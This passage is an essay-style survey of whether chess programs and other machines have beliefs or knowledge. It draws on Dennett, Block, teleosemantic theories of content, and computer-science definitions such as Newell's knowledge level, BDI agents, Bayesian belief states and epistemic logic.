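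He applied this to a chess computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. Under these rules, someone could build a working computer out of cells and run a chess program on it, though it might need trillions of cells. Even though we can see every cell and know the rules exactly, it would be far quicker to predict what happens next by working out White's best move than by calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

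This is a good answer to the charge that belief is only a name for our ignorance.

The thermostat does much worse by this measure. "It closes the switch when the temperature falls below 64 degrees" is as short as any description in terms of beliefs, and predicts just as much. Dennett was willing to call the thermostat an intentional system, but a degenerate one whose beliefs have hardly any content. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and an engineer could attach the same mechanism to a water tank or a train, where it would control the water level or the speed. Dennett then imagined a thermostat that could also see people shivering, infer from being in Winnipeg in December that it was probably cold, and choose and buy its own fuel. As it gained such abilities, it would become harder to use for anything except heating a room, and it would become more reasonable to say that it had beliefs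 about heat and about that room.

Deep Blue does far better than the thermostat on Dennett's test in one respect, because its states could hardly have stood for anything but chess. But its internal workings would have been the same if the operator had typed in moves from a game in another city. The test therefore supports saying that Deep Blue had beliefs about the position, but not about the particular board in front of Kasparov.

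*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter test. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many things it senses, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. What they have in common is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. By this standard, a thermostat would seem to have no beliefs, because one simple mechanism explains every occasion on which it closes the switch. Deep Blue is a less clear case, because a single procedure produced all its moves, but knowing the procedure would not help anyone predict a move unless they could also carry out the search.

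### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block described a harder case in 1981. He imagined a machine whose programmers had stored every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

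A chess version would store every possible game along with a good reply at each point. Nobody could build it, because the possible sequences of moves soon outnumber the particles in the universe, as the philosopher Tim van Gelder points out in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997). But engineers do build small tables of this kind, such as Deep Blue's tables of lost endgame positions. A program could use such a table to play without ever turning a win into a draw or a loss, by choosing moves that left its opponent in a lost position. An onlooker could predict its play very well by asking which moves kept the win.

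Dennett argued in *True Believers* that his test severely constrains a believer's inner structure, even though it seems to concern only behaviour. In practice this is surely right about people, since nothing could behave as flexibly as a person without a complicated inner structure. But Block only needs his machine to be possible, and the endgame table already exists. The argument about patterns doesn't exclude the table either. "It plays moves that keep the win" describes the program's play far more briefly than the table does, so the pattern is real by Dennett's standard.

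Dennett could consistently accept this and say that the program has beliefs about the positions in its table, but that would overlook a difference in how widely a change affects play. If an engineer raised the value of the queen in Deep Blue's evaluation function, the machine might play differently in thousands of positions. If he changed the table's entry for one position, the change would affect play only in the few positions that lead to it in one move. Beliefs seem more like the value of the queen. A woman who believes that the last bus leaves at eleven can use that belief to decide when to put on her coat, whether to have another drink and what to tell a friend who is also going home.

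Dennett's improved thermostat suggests the same idea, because he says its richer connections give each state a larger role. We could therefore require a belief to be a state that the system uses in many different decisions. This would exclude the table and probably McCarthy's thermostat, while still allowing that Deep Blue had beliefs. But this requirement concerns what happens inside a system, so anyone who accepts it gives up the claim that successful prediction is enough.

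### Was Deep Blue intelligent?

Many commentators on the 1997 match said that Deep Blue had no intelligence because it searched blindly through millions of moves without understanding the position. McDermott rejected this argument in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*. He thought that any real explanation of intelligence would have to break it down into small, unintelligent steps, which would look as blind as Deep Blue's. He compared the argument to saying that people can't recognise words using hidden Markov models, the mathematical method behind most speech recognition at the time, because they have never heard of such models. Neural networks have since replaced that method in most systems, but his point still holds, because we don't know by introspection how we recognise a word.

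Dennett argued along the same lines in MIT Technology Review (2007), asking, "what do neurons know about chess?" He also suggested, more speculatively, that Kasparov's brain was itself a massively parallel search engine with very good ways of ignoring unlikely moves. As Dennett said, nobody knows how Kasparov's brain chose its moves, so there was little evidence that its methods were like Deep Blue's either.

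McDermott nevertheless began by agreeing that Deep Blue was not intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could win a game of chess, but it could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. By the end of the essay he was calling it a "little bit" intelligent, and said that it knew a tremendous amount about an incredibly narrow area.

Van Gelder was more generous, and concluded that Deep Blue really did think about its moves. He noted that chess is a formal system, in which the rules settle exactly what the moves are and nothing outside the board matters. But a machine still can't examine every line to the end, so it needs rules of thumb about which positions are promising, and Deep Blue had many of them. He credited it with significant intelligence in one formal domain and none anywhere else. It lacked common sense, which we need when nobody can list the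 options or say in advance what might be relevant. He guessed that machines might take centuries to acquire it, which now looks much too pessimistic, since language models can discuss almost any everyday subject.

McDermott and van Gelder disagreed more about whether intelligence has to be broad than about Deep Blue. Belief doesn't seem to require breadth, since a creature could have beliefs about only one subject. Van Gelder's point about formal systems also helps explain why the intentional stance works so well for chess programs. In the position with the rook on e1, we could list all 20 moves and say exactly what would count as winning, which we can hardly ever do when we predict what a person will say.

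McDermott also had some evidence from Deep Blue's internal calculations. He wrote that chess masters could read a log of them, and that this was why IBM refused to give Kasparov the logs during the match. Handing them over would have been like bugging the hotel room where Kasparov discussed strategy with his assistants. If McDermott was right, someone who said that Deep Blue was considering a rook move could be describing an actual step in its calculations, as well as making a good guess about what it would do next.

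## The view that a state's history and function decide what it is about

Chess masters could read Deep Blue's log only because they knew which symbols stood for rooks and which for squares. A third group of philosophers asks what makes a state stand for anything, whether or not somebody reads it. They answer that it depends on the state's function. On this view, a state in a chess program represents a weak king if its function is to carry the information that the king is weak and it guides the program's play because it carries that information. Philosophers call these theories teleosemantic because they explain meaning by purpose.

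The idea of function comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is how earlier hearts kept animals alive. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has that function, which is why we can call it defective.

### How a state can be wrong

On a simpler theory, a state means whatever regularly causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why this fails. Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Cats cause the state she is in, but now a small fox has caused it too. According to the simple theory, the state must then mean "a cat or a small fox", so Joan is right after all, and the same reasoning would make every mistake true.

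The same applies to the chess program whose operator mistyped a move. Its record of a pawn on h7 can result from a pawn on h7 or from a typing error, so under the simple theory it would mean "the pawn is on h7 or somebody has mistyped", and it could never be false. If the record's function is to match the board, we can call it false when it doesn't, just as we can say that the damaged heart is failing. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, considers it an advantage of these theories over their rivals that they explain error, but he adds that they are controversial because they make a creature's past affect what it is thinking now.

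### Dretske's version: learning

Fred Dretske began with what he called indication. A state R indicates a condition C if C is present and, given normal background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1

so that R never occurs without C. By this definition nothing can indicate falsely. Dretske therefore said that a representation is a state with the *function* of indicating something, which it may fail to do. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he argued that for a state's meaning to explain what a creature does, the creature must have learned to use the state. Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the theory as three conditions:

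1. The system has internal states of some type R that are correlated with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states are correlated with that feature.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system goes into a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, finds them good to eat, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. The state came to cause pecking because it occurred when red pellets were present, so Dretske would say that the bird pecks because it believes there are red pellets in front of it.

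A thermostat meets the first condition, since it has a state that correlates with low temperatures, but it did not learn to turn on the heat. An engineer who knew what the state indicated connected it to the furnace. The engineer's reasons explain why the thermostat turns on the heat when it is cold, and the thermostat has no reasons of its own. McCarthy was willing to say that his thermostat believed the room was too cold, but Dretske would not have explained its behaviour that way.

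Dennett asked why the connection had to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. One reply is that if evolution or design were enough, plants and thermostats would act on their thoughts. For example, the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some state that correlates with the season. Butlin finds this reply too simple. He suggests that agents need some independence from what their designers knew, though he admits that this needs a fuller defence. Dennett's question is hard to answer for animals too, because some of their perceptual abilities are innate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske required learning for any definite content in 1986, but by 1988 he seems to have required it only for content that explains behaviour. On the later view, a thermostat's state could be about the temperature without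 giving the thermostat a reason to do anything.

### Millikan's version: selection

Ruth Millikan explains content by how one part of a system uses what another part produces, and her theory also covers signals between animals. When a beaver senses danger, it splashes its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. The first beaver is the signal's producer and the others are its consumers. Diving in response to a splash helped earlier beavers survive when there was danger and wasted their energy when there wasn't. So the splash means that there is danger here now, even when it is a false alarm, because the consumers' response can do its job as it did in the past only if there is danger.

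*Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) uses monkeys' alarm calls to make the same point, that the behaviour of the animals responding to a call determines when the call is true. Inside one animal, the producer might be the visual system and the consumer the mechanism that moves the tongue or limbs. Millikan doesn't require the signal to guarantee anything. Nine in ten of a beaver's splashes could be false alarms, so long as the tenth saved enough beavers to keep the habit going. The lack of a guarantee suits chess, where a weak king often survives.

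### A weak king in Deep Blue and AlphaZero

One term in Deep Blue's evaluation function lowers the machine's score for a position when the pawns in front of its king are gone. The term meets Dretske's first condition, because a circuit responds to that arrangement of pieces, but it fails the other two if an engineer set its value by hand. In that case, the fact that players with exposed kings tend to lose helps explain the value only because the engineer knew it. If the engineer had thought an exposed king was an advantage, the machine would have kept exposing its king until he changed the value.

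Now suppose that AlphaZero has a unit whose activity *h* is 1 when the player's king is exposed and 0 otherwise. (Finding out what a trained network really contains takes experiments, and a feature may be spread over many units.) The unit affects the estimated result through a weight *w*. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the rest of the network contributes nothing to the estimate, so that v = wh. Training reduces the squared error (z − v)², where z is the actual result, by changing the weight after each position:

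w ← w + 2η(z − wh)h

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. When the king is safe, *h* is 0 and the weight stays as it was. When the king is exposed, the weight moves a little towards the result of that game. If players in such positions win 20% of their games, draw 20% and lose 60%, the average result is −0.4, and the weight will settle near −0.4. If the unit had come on at random, in positions that were won as often as lost, the weight would have settled near zero and the unit would have had no influence.

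This meets Dretske's third condition. The unit lowers the estimate because its activity correlates with exposed kings, and no engineer needed to know that exposed kings were bad. By Dretske's test, then, AlphaZero avoids a move because it would expose its king, whereas Deep Blue avoids the same move because its engineers thought exposed kings were dangerous. Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because an artificial thing could not be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks five years earlier.

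Millikan's test doesn't separate the two machines so sharply. In both, one part produces a signal about the king and a search uses it to choose a move. Training fitted these parts together in AlphaZero, and engineers did so in Deep Blue, but engineers also select. If they tried several values for the term and kept the one that won the most test games, the final term was there because of what it did. Even if they never tested it, Millikan allows a new thing to take its function from the mechanism that produced it, which here would be the engineers' minds. So on her theory both signals can be about an exposed king and can be wrong about it.

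The remaining difference is that Deep Blue's signal gets its function from its engineers. Searle would say that this makes its meaning relative to them. A theory that aims to explain where meaning comes from must also explain the engineers' purposes, by tracing them back to evolution and learning. But a function that comes from engineers is still enough to distinguish a correct signal from an incorrect one. Nicholas Shea, who has developed a more recent theory of this kind, also accepts functions that come from design.

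### Butlin on learning to act

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too permissive. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet assigned a probability to each category for a given picture, and the training procedure then used the correct label to adjust its weights. Some pattern of activity in the network came to correlate with pandas, and the network learned to answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore seems to meet Dretske's conditions, but it has no goal, although it has a function, as a heart does.

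Butlin locates the difference in the two kinds of training. AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the right output for each input and the outputs have no effect on what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward, and each action affects the next situation. A system that learns this way can learn to do something unrewarding now because it makes a reward possible later. DQN, a program that learned Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score, did so by estimating Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. In simplified form, it corrected each estimate like this:

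Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action that looks best there, γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a program can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or go through a door, which earns 0 points but leads to a chest worth 10. All its estimates start at zero, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9. After one try at each, it values the coin at 1, the chest at 10 and the door still at 0. The next time it uses the door, the door's estimate rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9, and from then on it chooses the door over the coin for the sake of the chest that follows.

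Butlin defines an agent as a system that has learned to produce some of its outputs by a process sensitive to this kind of usefulness, and holds that only agents have goals. DQN is an agent, but AlexNet is not. A system that only plans with a model its programmer supplied is not an agent either, because it hasn't learned anything. That seems to exclude Deep Blue, even though it searches extensively. A robot programmed to take an efficient route through one maze is excluded for the same reason.

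AlphaZero also received the rules of chess from its programmers, but it learned from the results of finished games which positions were worth reaching. Butlin accepts even a method that averages the rewards that followed each choice, so AlphaZero very probably qualifies. It would still qualify after training stopped, because its moves would still result from that learning. AlphaGo's first policy network would not qualify, because it learned only to predict human players' moves. The humans chose those moves to win, but the network's training did not depend on where the moves led.

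In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that systems can act for reasons if they learn by reinforcement and search ahead with a model. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) holds that even learners without such a model can have intentions, although we usually associate intention with planning.

### Dung's five dimensions

Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doubts that a single test will do, and scores systems on five dimensions:

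- Goal-directedness is a matter of steadily seeking certain outcomes. Dung follows Dennett here, so a chess program has the goal of capturing a queen if saying so helps us to predict or understand it. A higher degree requires the system to represent how good outcomes are and which actions lead to them.
- Autonomy means starting one's own activity and, at a higher level, relying on what one has learned more than on what a designer put in.
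- Efficacy is the power to affect the world without somebody else's help. A program that acts in a video game has a little.
- Planning requires a learned sensitivity to what will be useful later.
- Intentionality, in Dung's special sense of the word, is acting for reasons.

Dung disagrees with Butlin about the last of these. He thinks searching ahead with a model is only the higher degree of goal-directedness. To act for reasons, a system would need beliefs that it can combine freely with one another and with different motives, and perhaps also the ability to reflect on its reasons and reject them. He lists humans, and perhaps some intelligent animals, as able to act for reasons, but no game-playing program.

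By these standards, Deep Blue is goal-directed, perhaps even in the higher degree, since it worked out which moves led to which positions and how good they were. Strangely, it would still score nothing for planning, because it learned none of this, even though it spent nearly all its time planning. Dung says elsewhere that AlphaGo's simulations show that it has some ability to plan, and the same reasoning applies to Deep Blue's search. It seems better to treat looking ahead and having learned to look ahead as separate abilities, both of which AlphaZero has.

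### Is training the right kind of history?

Natural selection works on a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of offspring, but gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, has no population. It calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes all the changes at once. The philosopher Justin Garson has argued that selection doesn't require copying, only that some features last longer than others because of their effects. Shea instead counts learning from feedback as a second source of functions.

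Some limit is necessary, since many things persist because of their effects. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who tries to mend it, but nobody thinks the leak's function is to poison them. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complicated systems that can reach the same outcome in varied circumstances. AlphaZero's training clearly did that. It also doesn't seem to matter for Dretske that the training procedure calculates its changes instead of trying them out, since the calculation used the results of real games.

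A critic could also say that AlphaZero's network did not learn anything, because a separate program written by engineers altered it. But the engineers did not have to know what that program would find. They supplied a way of learning, much as evolution gave the bird a taste for certain pellets, and Butlin points out that every real capacity to learn comes from evolution or design.

### The same network written by hand

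Suppose an engineer typed in the weights of a network identical to AlphaZero's. If she copied them from the trained network, they would still be what they are because of the games that AlphaZero played. But if she worked them all out from her own understanding of chess, then on Dretske's account only the trained network would have reasons, even though the two would play identically. Butlin draws a similar conclusion about a system that learns by supervised learning to imitate an agent perfectly. Millikan's theory is easier to accept here, because the typed network could get its functions from the engineer. The network that got its weights from a freak accident in a factory could not get functions this way.

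Philosophers usually discuss that possibility as Swampman, a perfect replica of a living person that forms in a swamp by pure chance. Swampman talks as the person would, but according to most teleosemantic theories he has no beliefs. Karen Neander replied that nothing so intricate ever arises in nature without selection, and that our habits of thought mislead us when we imagine a case where it does. She and Millikan also compared belief to water. People in 1700 could easily imagine water that was not H₂O, even though such water is impossible. David Papineau instead accepts that Swampman might have beliefs, and says that the theory only tells us what beliefs are in the actual world. Peter Schulte objects that, with this concession, the theory no longer explains what belief is.

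Butlin's defence bears more directly on machines. He argues that we can't distinguish AlexNet from DQN by looking only at how each produces an output in the moment, since neither does much reasoning first. But *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) distinguishes agents from other systems without appealing to history, by defining an agent as something that can model what would happen if it acted differently. The typed network, once attached to AlphaZero's search, would presumably meet this definition, and so would Deep Blue.

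Learning explains very well how AlphaZero came to have a state that tracks exposed kings. It is much less clear why a state that plays the same role should fail to be a belief because somebody designed it. The comparison with water would settle this only if we already had good reason to think that belief is a kind defined by its members' history.

### Winning, value or reward?

Even if training gives a state content, there may be several candidates for what that content is. The standard example is a frog that snaps at flies. The state that makes it snap might mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". Millikan's theory favours "food", because snapping helped earlier frogs only when it caught food. Neander's theory favours "small, dark, moving thing", because frogs' eyes have never been able to detect whether something is nourishing. If someone throws an inedible black pellet and the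 frog snaps at it, the frog is mistaken on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's.

Suppose AlphaZero's network gives a position the value 0.8. This number might mean that the pieces are in a certain kind of arrangement, that the player is likely to win, or that a reward of +1 is likely to follow. Neander's approach suits the unit for exposed kings, because the arrangement of the pieces causes the unit's activity. It suits the value less well, since a future win can't cause a present estimate, and she offered it only as a theory of perception. On Millikan's theory, the value's meaning depends on what had to be true for the search to succeed when it relied on high values in training, which is that positions with high values tended to lead to wins.

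Reward is harder to rule out. In training, good estimates led to good moves, then to wins, and then to rewards, which shaped the network's final weights. Biology has the same problem. In one example, a change in an antelope's haemoglobin lets it take up more oxygen, and so reach higher ground, eat better grass and live longer, and selection favoured the change for all of these effects. For desires, Papineau chooses the most immediate effect that belongs to the state itself, which would favour the win here because the reward comes after it. A simpler reason to prefer winning is that AlphaZero's estimates could still turn out right or wrong in its match games against Stockfish, when it was no longer training and no reward followed.

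Someone could reply that the value means the reward that *would* have followed. That reading agrees with "winning" in every game of chess, so the choice between them matters only where reward and success differ, as they can in programs whose goals generalise wrongly. Dennett thinks this kind of indeterminacy does no harm, which is probably right for most purposes but not all. AlphaZero learned its values from games in which it played both sides. Suppose it gives a position the value 0 while playing a beginner who is sure to blunder. The value is wrong if it means that this game will probably be even, but it may be exactly right if it means that players like AlphaZero come out even from this position. Millikan's theory supports the second reading, because all the games that shaped the value were between such players.

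Her theory also faces the objection that earlier frogs needed oxygen as well as food, so the frog's state should also mean that oxygen is present. Her defenders answer that only conditions specific to the state count, and oxygen was present whether or not the frog was in that state. By the same reasoning, nothing in AlphaZero means "this is a game", because every position it trained on was part of a game and so no state could have acquired the function of indicating that.

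## Belief and knowledge as technical terms in computer science

Computer scientists have their own definitions of belief and knowledge, which do not depend on a machine's history or on whether it has a mind. An engineer who says that one computer knows that another has received its message is usually making a claim she could prove from the system's design.

### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed a definition of knowledge in *The Knowledge Level* (1980), his address as the first president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He began with the fact that we can describe the same computer at several levels. At a low level it is a set of circuits with voltages and currents, higher up it is a machine that processes bits, and higher still it is a program that works on symbols. Each level has its own laws, so a programmer can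 predict what a program will do without knowing anything about circuits.

Newell proposed that there is another level above the program, where the system is an agent with a body, goals and knowledge. Its behaviour at this level follows one law, which he called the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. He defined knowledge as whatever we can attribute to an agent so that this principle lets us predict what it will do. If a chess program has the goal of winning and knows that moving its rook to e8 is checkmate, we can predict the move without knowing whether the program stores the position as a grid or a list.

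Newell's knowledge level is very close to Dennett's intentional stance. Newell insisted, as Dennett did about his patterns, that he was describing something real. He thought the levels of a computer system exist as much as anything does, and he offered the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that could turn out to be "dead wrong".

Newell distinguished a machine's knowledge from the structures inside it that represent that knowledge. He used the example of a chess player who wants to win. The facts that might matter to the player include whether the queen can take the pawn now, whether it could next move, and whether it could if the bishop moved or the rook were ever captured. This list has no obvious end, so a table of everything the player knew would have to be infinite. A program instead has some data and a set of procedures that can produce the entries it needs. Newell called these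 a representation of the knowledge, and thought of the knowledge itself as a specification of what the representation should be able to do.

The principle of rationality often fails to settle what an agent will do. Newell added further principles. One, for example, says that an agent with two goals prefers an action that achieves both, so someone who wants bread and a newspaper will go to a shop that sells both. But he did not think any set of principles would cover every case. His example was a short story by Frank Stockton in which a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful woman. Her lover must open one door, and if he finds the woman he will marry her. The princess wants him to live but does not want him to marry her rival. Even if we knew everything she knew, we could not work out which door she would point to. Newell called the knowledge level "radically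 incomplete" for this reason.

Newell also accepted that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. This has a strange result for chess, because the rules and the position together determine which moves would win against perfect play. By Newell's definition, Deep Blue knew the best move in every position, and so does the weakest program that has the rules and the position. Newell knew that people don't know all the consequences of a set of axioms. He replied that the knowledge level is an approximation, which works well for predicting that a man will find his way to his own bedroom and badly for predicting what he will make of unfamiliar mathematics. Where it predicts badly, we have to describe the program and how it searches. This reply is reasonable, but it means the knowledge level can't explain why one chess program is better than another. Newell published the address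 as an article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1982, and researchers still use his term.

### Programs with separate beliefs, desires and intentions

Some programmers make beliefs and goals separate parts of a program. In a belief-desire-intention program, the "beliefs" are a store of statements about the program's surroundings, the "desires" are outcomes it should bring about, and the "intentions" are the plans it is currently carrying out. The design draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that forming an intention saves people from having to weigh all their options again at every moment. The program repeats the following steps:

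1. It updates its store of statements from its sensors and messages.
2. It works out which of its desires it could now pursue.
3. It chooses one, finds a suitable plan in its library and adds the plan to its intentions.
4. It carries out the next step of the plan.
5. It drops the plan if the outcome has been achieved or if the statements in its store imply that the plan can't work.

Suppose a delivery robot is on its way to the lift, and its store contains the statements "the parcel is for room 12" and "the lift is working". When a message arrives that the lift has broken down, the robot replaces the second statement, drops its plan and looks for one that uses the ramp. An engineer can find out why it turned round by printing out the store and reading it.

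Fulbright (2022), in *The Expertise Level*, describes a similar kind of agent mathematically. A function chooses the agent's next action from its models of the world (M), goals (G), general knowledge (K), utilities (U) and current perceptions (T):

action: M × G × K × U × T → A

The utilities are numbers that set how much each goal matters at the moment. Recharging the batteries might have a low utility at the start of a journey and the highest of any goal when the batteries are nearly flat.

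Whether a program has beliefs in this sense depends on how its programmers organised it. Deep Blue had a record of the board but no separate store of statements and no library of plans, so it had no "beliefs". Another delivery robot might behave identically with all its rules mixed together, and it would have none either. The definition is useful for building and repairing programs of this type, but it doesn't help us decide whether any other program has beliefs.

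### Belief as a probability

A robot's sensors are often unreliable, so engineers may give it probabilities instead of plain statements. A belief state is a probability distribution over the facts that a system can't observe directly. When the system makes an observation *o*, it updates the probability of each possible state *s* by Bayes' rule:

b′(s) = P(o | s)b(s) / Σ P(o | s′)b(s′)

b(s) is the probability before the observation and b′(s) is the probability after it. P(o | s) is the chance of making that observation if *s* is the true state. The sum in the denominator runs over all possible states, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

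Suppose a cleaning robot has to reach the next room, and the door between may be open or closed. It starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. Its sensor reports "open" 90% of the time when the door is open, and 30% of the time when it is closed. If the sensor reports "open", the new probability that the door is open is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

A second report of "open" raises the probability that the door is open to 0.90. A third report of "closed" has a chance of 0.1 when the door is open and 0.7 when it is closed, so it lowers that probability to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.07), or about 0.56.

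These numbers can guide what the robot does. Suppose the route through the door takes two minutes if the door is open and ten if the robot finds it closed and has to turn back, while the long way round always takes five. The door route is quicker on average when the probability that the door is open is above 0.625. The robot should therefore choose the long way at the start, the door after one or two reports of "open", and the long way again after the report of "closed". Its belief state does much of what we expect of a belief, in that it represents the door as probably open, helps determine what the robot does, and can be mistaken. Poker programs use the same method for the cards their opponents may hold.

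However, the engineer has to choose the possible states, the starting probabilities and the figures for the sensor. The calculation also assumes that the sensor's errors are independent, so if a poster on the closed door makes the sensor report "open" every time, the robot will soon assign a probability close to 1 to the door being open. If someone has replaced the door with a curtain, the robot has no state for that and can't assign it a probability.

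### Knowledge as what a state guarantees

The computer scientist Stanley Rosenschein thought that the natural conception of a program's knowledge, as what its stored sentences say, was too narrow. In *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (1985), he contrasted it with the situated-automata approach, in which a machine's knowledge consists in how its state is related to the state of its environment. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, pointed out that a machine can have knowledge in this sense, and satisfy a standard logic of knowledge, without storing any formulas.

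This was also a practical way to build robots. A 1994 survey of agent design, in its section *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, describes a program called RULER that turned statements about the world into circuits. An engineer might tell RULER that it is raining whenever bit 1 is on, that the ground is wet whenever it is raining, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. She would then ask for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. RULER did all the reasoning in advance and produced a simple circuit, so the robot could respond to wet ground very quickly without reasoning about rain.

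The same idea is central to the study of distributed systems, in which several computers work together by exchanging messages. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, described such a system by its global state, which consists of the state *e* of the environment and the local state of each of the *n* machines:

s = ⟨e, l₁, …, lₙ⟩

A machine knows a fact in a given global state of the system if the fact is true in every global state in which the machine has the same local, or internal, state.

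The definition gives a sensible answer in the case of a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. The clock's hands would have been in the same position at any other time of day, so the clock did not know the time. The definition also resembles Dretske's notion of indication. Dretske had to appeal to functions to allow for error, but the computer science definition of knowledge doesn't need to allow for it, because nobody can know something false.

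### Does the program know who it is playing?

Imagine a program that plays noughts and crosses as X, and whose internal state is a record of the nine squares and nothing else. Its opponent may be Ann or Bob, and there may or may not be a prize for the winner. The program has just put its third X in the top row. Four situations are compatible with its state:

| Opponent | Prize? | "X has completed a line" | "The opponent is Ann" | "There is a prize" |
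|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | True | True | True |
| Ann | No | True | True | False |
| Bob | Yes | True | False | True |
| Bob | No | True | False | False |

The program knows that it has completed a line, because that is true in all four situations. It doesn't know that its opponent is Ann or that there is a prize, because each is false in two of the situations.

This is the answer most people would want, but the definition also has some odd results. The program knows that its opponent is either Ann or Bob, since that is true in every row, although it contains nothing about either of them. It even knows that it doesn't know which one it is playing, because its ignorance is the same in every row. Fagin and colleagues prove that anything with this kind of knowledge always knows what it doesn't know. They also note that philosophers have objected to similar principles as accounts of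 human knowledge, because people do not know everything that follows from what they know, and are often unaware of their own ignorance. They call their own notion of knowledge "external", meaning that the designer uses it to reason about a machine that could not answer a question about what it knows.

Now suppose Bob moves away, and the rules allow only Ann to play. The last two rows disappear from the table, and "the opponent is Ann" is true in both remaining rows. The program now knows it is playing Ann, although its code is the same. Whether it knows this depends on which situations the analyst counts as possible.

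Adding situations can also take knowledge away. Deep Blue's record of the board depended on an operator who typed in Kasparov's moves. If we leave out situations in which the operator mistypes a move, Deep Blue knew where the rooks were, but if we include them, it knew only which moves the operator had typed.

The definition also allows a program to know things it never uses. Suppose that Ann always makes the first move in the centre and Bob always makes it in the bottom right corner. As soon as the first nought appears, the program knows who it is playing. But it answers both openings with a cross in the top left corner, and it would play the same moves if it had no way to tell Ann from Bob. If Ann then takes the bottom right corner, or Bob takes the centre, the board is the same in both cases, so the program no longer knows who its opponent is. An engineer could prevent this by adding a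 bit to record the first move, but the bit would not affect the program's play unless a rule used it. In the terms we used for tree rings and key racks, the program's state carries information about its opponent without representing that opponent.

### Why engineers use the definition anyway

Engineers have less trouble choosing the situations, because they usually have to say what their system should cope with before they can build it. Suppose computer A sends a message to computer B over a line that may be broken. If the message arrives, B knows that the line is working, because B could not have received it otherwise. A does not know this, because A would be in the same state if the message had been lost. If B sends a reply and it arrives, A knows too, but B doesn't know that A knows. A could confirm this with another message, but then A would not know whether that message had arrived.

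Computer scientists say that a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that practical systems can't attain common knowledge in this strict sense, and described weaker kinds that they often can attain. This is useful to anyone who wants two computers to act together, since no number of confirmations will make them completely certain that they will. The result would be hard to state without some notion of what each computer knows.

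The definition can also show that an apparently harmless assumption matters. Suppose two robots observe the weather, exchange honest messages and never forget anything. The first is unsure whether it is raining, but knows that the second knows it is raining if it is, and doesn't know that it is dry if it is dry. The ordinary logic of knowledge allows this, but Fagin and colleagues explain why it can't happen. If it were dry, the second robot could honestly say "I don't know that it is raining", and the first would conclude that it was dry. But two robots can't discover that it is dry just by talking if neither already had any evidence of it, so it must be raining. This reasoning applies in every situation compatible with the first robot's state, so the first robot knows that it is raining after all.

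The argument fails if we replace "it is raining" with "the line between us is working", because it relied on a message that the second robot could always send, and the robot can't send one over a broken line. Computer A faced this case after sending its first message. If the line was working, B knew that it was, but if the line was broken, B didn't know that, because A might have sent nothing.

### Names that promise too much

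In these examples, an engineer can check whether a machine knows something by applying the definition, but programmers do not always have a definition in mind when they name part of a program. Drew McDermott, who would defend Deep Blue's intelligence in 1997, complained about this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976). He called such names "wishful mnemonics". Envisioning's online glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* explains the term as the habit of giving parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND, GOAL or BELIEVE without evidence that the parts do what the names suggest. Ireson-Paine's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* reports that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he was ridiculing.

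Deep Blue had a setting for draws called "contempt". The machine would have played the same moves if the engineers had given the setting another name, and probably nobody on the team thought that Deep Blue despised its opponents. But a newspaper reader who learned about the setting might well have thought it did. Calling a store of sentences "beliefs" could mislead readers in the same way.

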